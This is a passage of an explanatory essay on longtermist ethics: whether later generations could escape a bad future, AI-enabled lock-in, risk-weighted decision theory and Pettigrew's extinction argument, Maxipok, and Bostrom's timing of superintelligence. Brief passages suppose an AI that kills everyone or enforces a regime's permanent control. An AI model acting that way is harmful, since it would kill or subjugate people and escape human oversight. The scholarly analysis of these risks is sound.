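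Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer a rough calculation that supports the other two reasons. They guess a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings we would care about if we understood more. In that case, they assume, future altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on relieving existing suffering. They also guess that people will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on harmful ones. On these assumptions, humanity would prevent about twice as much suffering as it deliberately created. They call the inputs wild guesses and the result an upper bound. The calculation also leaves out suffering that people cause through indifference, which is the main worry about bad agents.

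### Will people come to agree about what is good?

Later generations are more likely to stop or avoid a bad future if they end up with values we would endorse after careful reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is unlikely that, given good conditions, most people with power would come to hold accurate moral views and act on them.

Most people today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. People's disagreements may grow as technology lets them pursue their final aims more precisely. Someone who values only pleasure might eventually want a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which could look like a disaster to someone who values the satisfaction of preferences. Forethought's essay compares moral reflection to walking. People who start together are still close after ten metres, whichever way they go, but after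 a hundred miles a small difference in direction leaves them far apart.

Past moral progress is weak evidence that values will keep improving. We judge past changes in values by the values they produced, so it is not surprising that they look like progress. The causes of those changes also may not last. For instance, if liberal values spread because they helped industrial economies grow, they might lose that advantage once machines do most of the work.

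Better moral advice from AI would help only people who wanted to follow it. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to reason about ethics better than any human, but point out that politicians usually choose advisers who already share their outlook. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so strange or demanding that people prefer not to learn them. If there are none, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions.

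These arguments give more reason to doubt that humanity will reach an excellent future than that it will avoid a terrible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether humanity will achieve most of the value it could, which on many moral views requires agreement about fine details. People who disagree about which pleasures are best can still agree to close a torture chamber. Escaping a bad future requires only this limited agreement, though people must also notice the victims and care about them.

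Later generations may avoid a bad future even if most people do not care about what would make it bad. If the majority were indifferent to the welfare of conscious software and could improve it cheaply, a minority that cared could pay them to do so. Forethought's essay describes this kind of moral trade as the most promising route to a very good future. But the minority would need some wealth and power, and a majority could still ban what the minority valued most.

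Bargaining also allows extortion. Someone who did not care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless people who did care handed over resources. If people carried out such threats, the result could be worse than extinction, because suffering may take far fewer resources to produce than the happiness that would make up for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they have not studied this problem in depth.

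MacAskill now expects the future, if humanity survives, to achieve between 5% and 10% of its possible value, up from below 1% in his 2022 book. Both estimates are positive, so his case for preventing extinction does not depend on later generations being able to stop or avoid a bad future. The revision also shows how much one person's judgement about the long-term future can change in three years.

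### How soon might the choice close?

Even wise and altruistic people cannot use an exit that an earlier generation has closed. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that such exits could close within our lifetimes. He uses a broader definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society is locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. This includes a regime whose rulers could change course but almost certainly never will, which makes q close to zero.

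In the past, regimes changed because rulers died, their successors had different values, new technology upset the balance of power, or foreign rivals invaded. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all of these causes. A world government could train an AI to enforce its constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of it in several places. The government could occasionally reload the original version to check that later ones still had the same goals. Rulers might also extend their own lives indefinitely or design their successors to be loyal. A population designed to approve of its government would need little surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel.

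The long-term outcome could be decided well before anyone can secure power forever. A government confident of holding power for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Space settlement could lead to lock-in even without a world government. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first may be able to keep them permanently. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Any agreement not to settle space would therefore have to be in place before anyone had the technology to do so.

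Overall, he estimates that the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible values are spread) will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of the fall to come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement, not the result of a model, and it depends on his assumption that AI as capable as people in all areas is reasonably likely to arrive in our lifetimes and to speed up technological development enormously.

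In an online discussion run by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, MacAskill said that lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he had not thought about it much and that the answer might depend on what lock-in meant. He also worried that the effects of attempts to improve values and institutions would fade over time unless some event locked them in.

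If Mogensen is right that changes in values tend to fade, bad values should fade too, and people will have more chances to leave a bad future. But people already alive may make much of the choice if MacAskill is right. The case for deferring to later generations depends on their having more time to reflect and knowing much more than we do, but people who decide in twenty years may not be much wiser than we are.

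### When later people would choose badly

Survival gives people the chance to create a bad future as well as to stop one. A commenter on the 2023 post calls this danger "option disvalue". Like option value, it is already part of the expected value of survival.

Another commenter on the post worries that even thoughtful humans might use their power in terrible ways. They might risk extreme suffering for a chance of enormous happiness, or think that wrongdoers deserve severe punishment. The commenter would value the option more if he could exercise it himself, and does not trust humanity as a whole to make the choices he would.

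Generations can also disagree because they discount the future at different rates. Suppose that people fifty years from now can start a project that would raise total welfare by 2 a year for its first fifty years and then lower it by 1 a year forever. The project looks worthwhile at any discount rate above about 0.8%. If they used a rate of 2%, they would value it at +45 and go ahead. A planner today with a rate of 0.1% would value the same decision at −812. That planner would prefer that later people never had the choice.

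The disagreement matters much less when today's planner is the impatient one. If today's planner discounted at 2% and the later generation at 0.1%, the later generation would reject the project. Today's planner would count that as a loss of only about 16, because a high discount rate gives little weight to anything after the first fifty years.

These examples assume that the two rates differ in pure time preference. If later people discounted more heavily because their extinction hazard was higher, the planner would have no reason to object. They would know more about their chances of survival, and the planner would adopt their rate after learning what they knew.

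Generations can disagree even if they all discount welfare by the same rule. Suppose that each generation discounts welfare by 3% a year over its own next fifty years and by only 0.1% a year after that. People in year 50 will have to choose between 10 units of welfare immediately and 15 units in year 100. People today discount the wait between those two dates at only 0.1% a year, so they prefer the 15 units. People in year 50 discount the same wait at 3% a year, so they value the 15 units at only 3.3 and take the 10.

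Later generations might also be more patient than we are. Forethought's essay notes that people who care about the distant future tend to save more, so their share of the world's wealth could grow. At a 5% return, a fund that reinvests everything grows about 130-fold in a century, while one whose owners spend the return does not grow. But patient people can have selfish or mistaken aims, and a lock-in could come before their savings have had time to grow.

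A patient planner who expects impatient successors could try to bind them, for example with a permanent ban on projects that leave later people worse off. But if the planner misjudged which projects those are, the ban would stop better-informed people from correcting the mistake.

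## How does aversion to risk change the comparison?

In a calculation of expected welfare, a small chance of a wonderful future offsets an equal chance of an equally terrible one. Some philosophers think a rational person may give the terrible future more weight. Someone who does can rank survival below extinction even when survival has positive expected value, and has more reason to care whether people could escape a bad future.

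In the economic models of extinction, "risk aversion" concerned the falling value of extra consumption. The caution discussed here applies to welfare itself.

### Giving worse outcomes more weight

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that expected utility cannot explain. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In each pair, the two options give the same result in 89% of cases. In the other 11%, both pairs offer the same choice between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Someone who maximises expected utility therefore has to choose the safer option both times or the riskier one both times.

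The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility to allow for such preferences. The calculation starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by a weight. If the possible outcomes are u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, from worst to best, the value of a gamble is

**u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …**

Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, p₃ is the probability of getting at least u₃, and the function r turns each probability into a weight. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², each improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability, so the person is risk-averse.

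Suppose that survival has a 0.6 probability of leading to a future worth +100 and a 0.4 probability of leading to one worth −100, while extinction is worth zero. The expected utility of survival is +20. With r(p) = p², the improvement of 200 from the worse future to the better one gets a weight of 0.36 instead of 0.6, so survival is worth −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28 and ranks below extinction. Squaring the probability is equivalent to valuing survival by the worse of two independent runs of history, since both runs turn out well only 36% of the time.

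Now suppose people end the bad future half the time. Survival then has a 0.6 chance of +100, a 0.2 chance of zero and a 0.2 chance of −100. Its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.64 × 100 + 0.36 × 100, which is zero.

| Chance that people end the bad future | Expected utility of survival | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +20 | −28 |
| 50% | +40 | 0 |
| 100% | +60 | +36 |

A perfect exit adds 40 to expected utility but 64 to the risk-weighted value, so a risk-averse person gains more from it. But the exit also has to be more reliable for survival to be better than extinction. In the earlier example of a future worth +100 or −300, the required chance of stopping the bad future rises from two thirds to just over 91% with r(p) = p².

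### Pettigrew's challenge to longtermism

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies Buchak's theory to a donor who can do nothing, support an imaginary charity that prevents extinction, or support another that works towards a peaceful end to humanity. He measures value in years of extraordinarily happy life.

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
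|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years for ten billion people | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| A billion miserable years for ten billion people | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Each charity changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. By expected utility, preventing extinction is clearly best, adding about a billion happy years of life in expectation. With the risk function r(p) = p^1.5, the order reverses, and the charity that hastens extinction comes first. Pettigrew calls this risk aversion moderate. Someone with it would accept 35 units for certain instead of a 50% chance of 100.

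The reversal happens mainly because the weight on the best future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million. The weight on the worst future rises only from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 7 million. To reach this result, the donor therefore has to nearly ignore the small chance of the best future, but doesn't need an exaggerated fear of the worst one.

Pettigrew's argument about risk-averse donors has four premises:

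1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends, using some attitudes of the person choosing and some that morality sets.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. The person should use their own probabilities and attitude to risk, if these are reasonable, but should take the value of each outcome from morality.
4. On present evidence, hastening extinction then has the highest value for anyone who is moderately risk-averse.

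Pettigrew extends the conclusion to everybody by changing the third premise. Under the new premise, the decision-maker should combine the risk attitudes of everyone the choice might affect and give extra weight to the more cautious ones. He supports this with the case of eight roped climbers whose leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. All eight care equally about reaching the summit and avoiding injury, but three would turn back and five would go on. He thinks the leader should turn back.

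Buchak had already proposed that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew finds this too strict, because it would let a one-in-a-million chance that the person is very cautious determine the choice. He also limits his own principle to choices that might cause harm. Since most people are risk-averse and future people probably will be too, he thinks his principle may require enough caution to favour extinction.

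He does not recommend hastening extinction. He is challenging the longtermist assumption that morality requires people to maximise expected value. He says that many readers will take his conclusion as a reason to reject longtermist ethics, but writes, "I remain agnostic on the conclusion we should draw." He hopes readers will think harder about risk without changing where they donate.

Pettigrew shows that his ranking holds whatever the probability of extinction this century, but it depends heavily on the probability of the miserable future. With r(p) = p^1.5, preventing extinction comes first again if that probability is below about 1 in 24 million instead of 1 in 10 million, and nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish the two. The ranking also changes if art, science and other achievements make the happy future about three times as valuable. For more cautious donors, with r(p)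 = p², preventing extinction comes first only if the miserable future's probability is below about 1 in 100 million.

### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case more simply by arguing that the leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without knowing how cautious the patient is. If attitudes to risk are only personal judgements about how to pursue one's goals, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason for others to defer to them, except perhaps elected representatives and legal proxies.

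An example in Mogensen (2024), *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, shows a deeper conflict. An official must choose between two policies whose results for two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, depend on a draw from 100 tickets. Both people have the preferences that Allais described.

| Policy | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Afryea $1M, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5M, Beom-seok $1M | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1M |
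| Second | Afryea $1M, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1M, Beom-seok $5M | Afryea $1M, Beom-seok $0 |

Both people prefer the second policy, which gives Afryea $1 million for certain and gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million. But whichever ticket comes up, both policies give out the same two prizes, so an official who cares only about total welfare has no reason to prefer either. Mogensen concludes that respect for people's attitudes requires the second policy, and that this respect cannot come from a concern for good outcomes alone. Pettigrew addresses his argument to people who judge actions only by their outcomes, so they need not accept his principle.

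According to Mogensen, Pettigrew replied in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that utilitarianism determines how good each outcome is but not how cautious to be, so only the degree of caution has to be justifiable to the people affected. Mogensen answers that this requirement still has to come from outside utilitarianism. He adds that the official could not defend the first policy to Afryea and Beom-seok by citing their shared caution, because the two policies would tie under any attitude to risk.

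Future people raise a further problem, because today's choices affect both who will exist and how cautious they will be. In one of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's cases, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or wait and have a different child in her thirties. The first child would have either a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The second would be sure to have a satisfactory life but would grow up loving risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice, because a cautious attitude favours the sure satisfactory life and a risk-loving one favours the gamble.

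Judging each option by the attitudes it would create avoids that puzzle but raises another. Parents would have reason to move to a slightly worse neighbourhood if growing up there made their children less averse to risk, because the same gamble looks better to a less risk-averse person.

Mogensen also doubts that a gamble has any value for a person who exists in only some of its outcomes. Chichilnisky and colleagues' convention of giving non-existence a utility of zero would supply such a value, but he finds it as hard to believe as the idea that logic has a temperature. An official could consider only people who are certain to exist, but that would leave out nearly everyone in the long-run future. Mogensen also tests a rule that values the gamble for each possible population and combines the results. In his example, adding one person with a life worth living to one outcome lowers the gamble's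 value from 6.67 to 4.56.

### Would hastening extinction follow?

These objections don't affect Pettigrew's argument about risk-averse donors, because those donors use their own attitude to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply separately that even if preventing a long miserable future is the overriding aim, the donor could work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the probability of misery by making good or middling futures more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. In Pettigrew's model with r(p) = p^1.5, a charity that turned miserable futures into mediocre ones would need to prevent only about 60% as much misery as the extinction charity to do equally well.

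Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that there is no peaceful route to extinction. Voluntary extinction would need everyone's cooperation, and any realistic attempt would involve violence and make a long, miserable future more likely. Pettigrew's imaginary charity therefore has no real counterpart. They leave open whether an early, painless extinction would be better than a late one if people could choose it.

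### Is this kind of caution rational?

A more direct reply is to reject Buchak's theory. Suppose that survival has an 80% chance of leading to +100 and a 20% chance of −100, while extinction is worth zero. With r(p) = p², survival is worth +28, so a cautious official prefers it to extinction. Now suppose that an asteroid will kill everyone unless a deflection mission succeeds, which has a 50% chance of happening. The mission gives a 40% chance of +100, a 50% chance of zero and a 10% chance of −100, so its risk-weighted value is −3. The official would rather let the asteroid hit than attempt the mission, despite thinking that its success would be better than extinction.

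This violates the independence axiom of expected utility, which implies that if survival is better than extinction, any chance of survival is better than none. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson (2022) treats independence as highly plausible. He also cites a family of arguments, begun by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955, that anyone who adds up welfare across people but is sensitive to risk must give up some very plausible principle.

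Pettigrew once argued that rationality requires maximising expected utility, as did the philosopher Rachael Briggs. Buchak replied in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that neither argument succeeds. Her theory fits the Allais choices, which many people still find reasonable after reflection. But those choices are about money, so fitting them is weak support for letting the asteroid hit.

Caution also matters less when someone faces many independent gambles, because gains and losses largely cancel out. With r(p) = p², a single gamble with a 60% chance of +100 and a 40% chance of −100 has a risk-weighted value of −28, but a hundred independent gambles of this kind have a combined value of about +1,450. Humanity's survival is closer to a single gamble, so this effect does little to reduce the importance of caution there.

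### When an option is worth less than nothing

Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility and updates correctly never loses by accepting free information. This guarantee fails for risk-weighted expected utility. Suppose again that 80 out of 100 equally likely futures are worth +100 and 20 are worth −100, so carrying on regardless has a risk-weighted value of +28. A warning system would sound an alarm in 18 of the 20 bad futures, but also in 40 of the 80 good ones.

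If the alarm sounds, 40 of the 58 remaining possibilities are good. Carrying on is then worth about −5, so cautious people stop. If the alarm stays silent, they carry on. Viewed from today, the result is a 40% chance of +100, a 58% chance of zero and a 2% chance of −100, which is worth only +12. The warning system therefore lowers the value of survival by 16, and a cautious planner would pay to have it switched off. A planner who maximised expected utility would carry on even after an alarm, so the system would do no harm.

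The planner and the people who hear the alarm have the same values and the same attitude to risk, yet they disagree about what to do. The false alarms cut the chance of a good future from 80% to 40%, which reduces its weight from 0.64 to 0.16. People who have heard the alarm no longer take into account the cases where it stays silent. If the planner could bind them to ignore the alarm, the loss would disappear, but the plan would no longer be adaptive.

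Option value can therefore be negative for a risk-averse planner when the information is unreliable. If people always learned exactly which future they were in and could stop without losing anything, even a risk-averse planner would welcome the adaptive plan, which would be worth +64 in this example.

Buchak defends refusing free information because it may mislead. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* argues that, if her kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can also be commendable as a way of forming accurate beliefs. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a case without misleading evidence, in which the loss comes from gaining a useful ability.

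Their case has two planets, ours and another. There is a 70% chance that civilisations on both become utopias, worth +100 each, and a 30% chance that both become dystopias, worth −100 each. With r(p) = p², letting civilisation develop on one planet is worth −2, so people would rather end it. They can die out now and let civilisation develop on the other planet, which is worth −2, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of working and would let them prevent civilisation there too before they die out.

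For a risk-averse person, waiting has a value of −15.5, even though it could spare the other planet a gamble that person considers unacceptable. The technology adds an intermediate outcome in which both planets are empty. This reduces the weight on the best outcome by three quarters, from 0.49 to about 0.12, but reduces the weight on the worst by less than half, from 0.51 to about 0.28. A risk-averse person may therefore have to reject a common reason for keeping humanity alive, which is that later people might be able to prevent disasters elsewhere.

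The guarantee can still fail if we reject Buchak's theory. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that even people who maximise expected utility must sometimes refuse free, relevant information if they are unsure that they will update on it correctly. A planner who leaves a decision to future generations has good reason to doubt that they will update correctly.

### What if the future has no expected value?

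Both expected welfare and the usual formula for option value assume that the future has an expected value. Wilkinson argues that it may not, even if every possible future has a finite value. He illustrates this with the Pasadena game, which gives a 1/2 chance of a value of 2, a 1/4 chance of −2, a 1/8 chance of 8/3, a 1/16 chance of −4, and so on. The outcomes contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. Adding these terms in a different order can give any total, and no order is the correct one.

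His model of the future has a similar problem. Humanity spreads into clusters of settlements so far apart that no disaster can reach them all, and each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out, so enormous futures remain fairly likely. In his simplified version, quadrupling a given size only halves the chance that the future exceeds it. Each fourfold step therefore adds about twice as much to the sum as the one before. The good futures add up to plus infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity, so their total is undefined.

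The model may well be wrong, because endless growth may be physically impossible or some disaster may be able to strike every cluster at once. But Wilkinson points out that any nonzero probability that the model is right makes the whole calculation undefined. Expected value then cannot even rank saving a child's life above doing nothing, if the long-run prospects are otherwise the same.

He assumes that a life counts equally whenever it occurs. Pure time preference would make the sum finite if the discount rate were higher than the fastest growth the analyst thought possible in the expected number of clusters. Anyone who rejects pure time preference needs another solution.

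Wilkinson considers a utility function that flattens out for both very large gains and very large losses. His example, a square root, is not quite flat enough, but a cube root would work. Someone with this kind of function is cautious about gains but willing to gamble over losses, which is different from Buchak's kind of caution. Buchak's theory can make matters worse, because with r(p) = p³ the good futures in Wilkinson's model add up to a finite amount while the bad ones still add up to minus infinity, so survival would be infinitely worse than extinction.

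Option-value reasoning only partly solves the problem. If people could leave every bad future, the negative half of the sum would disappear, but the positive half would still be infinite. Every policy that left some chance of survival would then have the same infinite value, so we couldn't use expected value to choose between them. If the exit fails in a fixed share of bad futures, however small, the negative half is infinite too and the total is undefined again. The negative half stays finite only if the chance of failure falls by more than half each time the bad future becomes four times as large. Critics of the option-value argument expect the opposite, because they think the worst futures will be the hardest to leave.

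Wilkinson's own solution, Invariant Value Theory, cuts off an equal sliver of probability at each end of the range, averages what remains, and takes the limit of that average as the slivers shrink. If enormous good and bad futures are equally likely, survival and extinction tie. If the good ones are even slightly more likely, reducing the risk of extinction is infinitely better than any finite benefit to people today, and if the bad ones are more likely, it is infinitely worse.

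Under this theory, if enormous good and bad futures would otherwise be equally likely, a 10% chance of leaving the bad ones is enough to make survival infinitely better than extinction. But people must have that chance even in the very largest futures, where they would have to stop a disaster spread across clusters that can no longer affect one another.

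## Which policies do the two objectives rank differently?

A policy can improve humanity's long-run prospects by lowering the risk of extinction, by making a good future more likely if humanity survives, by helping people notice and reverse a bad future, or by delaying a step that nobody could undo. An official who maximises expected welfare and one who wants to keep options open will both support the third kind of policy, but they can disagree about the other three.

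### What one percentage point is worth

Let s be the chance that humanity survives, p the chance that a surviving future is good, and q the chance that people in a bad future end it. A good future is worth G and a bad one −B. Extinction is worth zero, and so is a bad future that people end. Expected welfare is then

**W = s × [p × G − (1 − p) × (1 − q) × B]**

Suppose s is 90%, p and q are both 50%, G is 100 and B is 300. The value of survival, the part in square brackets, is then −25, so W is −22.5. The table shows how much W changes when each probability rises by one percentage point, first with these values and then with a higher q or a higher p.

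| One more percentage point of | Starting values | If q is 80% | If p is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival (s) | −0.25 | +0.20 | +0.88 |
| A good future given survival (p) | +2.25 | +1.44 | +2.25 |
| Ending a bad future (q) | +1.35 | +1.35 | +0.14 |

The numbers are illustrative, but the reasons for their signs apply generally. An extra percentage point of s is worth one hundredth of the value of survival, which can be positive or negative. An extra point of p always helps, because it replaces a bad future with a good one. An extra point of q also always helps, but much less when bad futures are already unlikely.

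A percentage point of p is worth more than a point of s in all three columns, partly because survival is already likely. If there were no bad futures, W would be s × p × G, and raising whichever probability was lower would be better. With a bad future worth −300 and a q of 50%, a point of s is worth more only if s is more than 60 percentage points below p.

Lowering the risk of a global catastrophe by one percentage point may also cost far more or far less than raising p or q by one. Shulman and Thornley could estimate the cost of a package of measures that they think would lower that risk by a tenth of a percentage point. It is much harder to say what would raise p or q by that much.

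Suppose an official maximised only the value of the exit, meaning what it adds compared with carrying on regardless. In this formula that value is s × (1 − p) × q × B, or 67.5 at the starting values. An extra percentage point of survival raises it by 0.75 and an extra point of q raises it by 1.35, but an extra point of p lowers it by 1.35 because the exit adds nothing in a good future. The official would therefore oppose making a good future more likely. Nobody recommends such a policy, but the example shows why option value works only as part of expected welfare, not as a separate target.

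The more sensible rule of keeping humanity alive so that later people can choose doesn't have this fault. It conflicts with expected welfare mainly over s, and only when people are too unlikely to leave a bad future. At the starting values, this means q is below two thirds.

### Which worlds a policy saves

The formula uses the same p whatever danger a policy removes. In *Which World Gets Saved*, Philip Trammell (2018) points out that this can be a mistake, because preventing a particular catastrophe makes a difference only in worlds where it would otherwise have happened, and those may be worse than the average world.

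His main example is about human nature. Violence may keep declining until people live in permanent peace, or anger and impulsiveness may always lead to new wars and mass torture. If the violent future would be bad enough, the possibility that war will end humanity is a safeguard, because extinction would prevent even worse suffering.

Suppose there is a 60% chance of the peaceful future, worth +100, and a 40% chance of the violent one, worth −100. An asteroid is equally likely to hit in either case, so deflecting it saves a future worth +20 on average. But a war that kills everyone might have a 10% chance if people are violent and only a 1% chance if they are peaceful. Then 87% of the worlds that an effective peace policy would save are violent, and the average future it saves is worth −74.

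With these values, preventing war has negative long-run value if war is more than one and a half times as likely in the violent world. If the violent future were worth +20 instead, preventing war would always have positive long-run value, but the average future it saved would be worth 30, compared with 68 for the asteroid policy. Trammell notes that his argument can change which risks deserve the most effort even if every surviving future is good.

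The same correction may apply to q, since people who come close to destroying themselves in a war might also be worse at agreeing to reverse a bad future. But the argument concerns only what happens after the danger has passed. A nuclear war would kill billions of people alive now, and preventing it would save them whatever their descendants were like.

Commenters on the essay questioned how far the argument goes. One said that many catastrophes would be accidents, which give little evidence of how violent people are. Trammell agreed that work against accidental nuclear war might not differ much from deflecting asteroids. Another commenter argued that people's behaviour depends heavily on their situation, so even a deliberate war would be weak evidence of how people will behave in the distant future. A third often used this kind of reasoning to compare policies but was not sure it had ever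 led to a useful conclusion.

These doubts make the correction smaller but don't remove the reason for it. The correction also favours some policies. Trammell suggests that persuading people to care about a wider range of beings might make wars less likely. Such persuasion would work only by making people more compassionate, so the worlds it saved would tend to be better than average.

### Maximising the chance of an acceptable future

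Bostrom's Maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. In the formula, that probability is s × p, or 45% at the starting values. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point raises it by half a point, so the rule favours the extra survival even though W falls. Raising q doesn't change the probability, because a bad future that people end by dying out is still an existential catastrophe. An exit counts under the rule only if people reform the bad future into an acceptable one.

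*Beyond Existential Risk* criticises Maxipok by dividing a policy's effect into two parts. Its existential impact is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by what the future would have been worth without the policy. Its trajectory impact is the new chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the change in the value of the future that follows. Maxipok is a good guide only if the policies with the greatest total impact also have close to the greatest existential impact.

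In the paper's main counterexample, governments can form a strong world government to stop terrorists from using biological weapons that could kill everyone. This would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5. Under Maxipok, governments should form the world government, even though doing so lowers expected value by 4.

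The example depends on the danger lasting only a century. If the 1% risk came back every century and the world government removed it for good, the accumulated risk without it would be almost 6% after six centuries, and the government would be worth having. A government that later people could dissolve once they had other defences would be better still. An official who wants to keep options open has a reason to look for that kind of compromise, and Maxipok alone does not provide that reason.

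Bostrom has defended the rule by arguing that likely futures may fall into two groups, one very good and one very bad. If so, nearly all of the difference anyone can make comes from moving the world from one group to the other. He suggested that civilisations that are good enough would gradually approach the best possible course. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines this idea and two other possible reasons for expecting such a division.

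One argument that civilisations will converge is economic. People's selfish wants may be limited, so as people become enormously rich, even a weak wish to do good could determine most of their spending. But some selfish wants, such as the wish to be richer than everybody else, have no limit when everyone has them. People might also spend their fortunes on mistaken ideals, for example by building ever more temples to their favourite god.

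Another possible reason is that value has a ceiling. If a happy, peaceful civilisation of a hundred billion people is already close to the best possible future, most futures in which humanity survives and does reasonably well will be about equally good. But suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Since there are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, the worst possible future would then be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Even a minuscule chance of it would make the expected value of survival negative, and following Maxipok would be a mistake.

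The remaining reason is that the best uses of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary good ones, so a future without them would be worth almost nothing by comparison. The evidence for this is thin, and the paper takes no position on it. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their next most intense. But in laboratory studies of light, sound and weight, perceived intensity rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus.

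It adds that the future need not fall into either group even if the best uses of resources are that much better. Different societies could control different parts of space, and some could use their share well while others used theirs badly. The future's total value would then depend on how much each society controlled, and a policy could raise that value by slightly increasing the share held by people with good values.

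Another defence of concentrating on catastrophes is that the effects of everything else will fade. The paper argues that this would justify a narrower rule of maximising the chance that a civilisation descended from ours survives. An AI that killed everybody and then built its own civilisation would satisfy that rule, so the rule would not support work to prevent such an AI.

These are good reasons to reject Maxipok as a strict rule, but Bostrom presented it as a rule of thumb and accepted that the concept of existential risk is less useful when futures vary continuously in value. The practical disagreement is about whether anyone can identify a change in values or institutions that will last for millions of years. If nobody can, reducing the risk of extinction may still be the best available policy, provided survival is worth having.

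### When to take an irreversible step

Delay can affect s, p and q at the same time. While people wait, they may learn how to take the step safely, but other dangers continue and any benefits arrive later. Researchers have worked out these effects in most detail for AI.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch an AI far more capable than humans if they care only about people alive now. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Without the AI, the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

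If the only choice were to launch immediately or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that the AI killed everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Being able to wait changes the answer a great deal. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch (2.5%) and m₁ the risk afterwards (about 0.07%). The chance that the launch is fatal falls at a rate r as safety research advances. Another year's wait lowers that chance, but some people die during the year who would otherwise have lived to benefit. Bostrom's formula implies that people should wait until the chance of a fatal launch has fallen to

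**(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

The figures below apply this rule to an initial risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in the risk of a fatal launch | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Waits are longest when safety progress is moderate. When progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough to gain most of the available safety.

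Discounting makes the very long lives that the AI might bring less valuable. If the only choice is to launch now or never, a 3% annual discount rate lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%. With 10% yearly progress, it lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. But if life after the launch would also be twice as good as life today, the same discounting shortens the best wait from 9.2 to 6.7 years, because people who discount the future prefer to have the better life sooner.

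These calculations produce a fixed date, but Bostrom also models a decision-maker who can respond to evidence. In this model, when an AI is ready to launch, its chance of killing everyone is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers continue to make it safer and test it each time they cut the risk by another fifth. An AI with a 20% chance of killing everyone fails a test 20% of the time.

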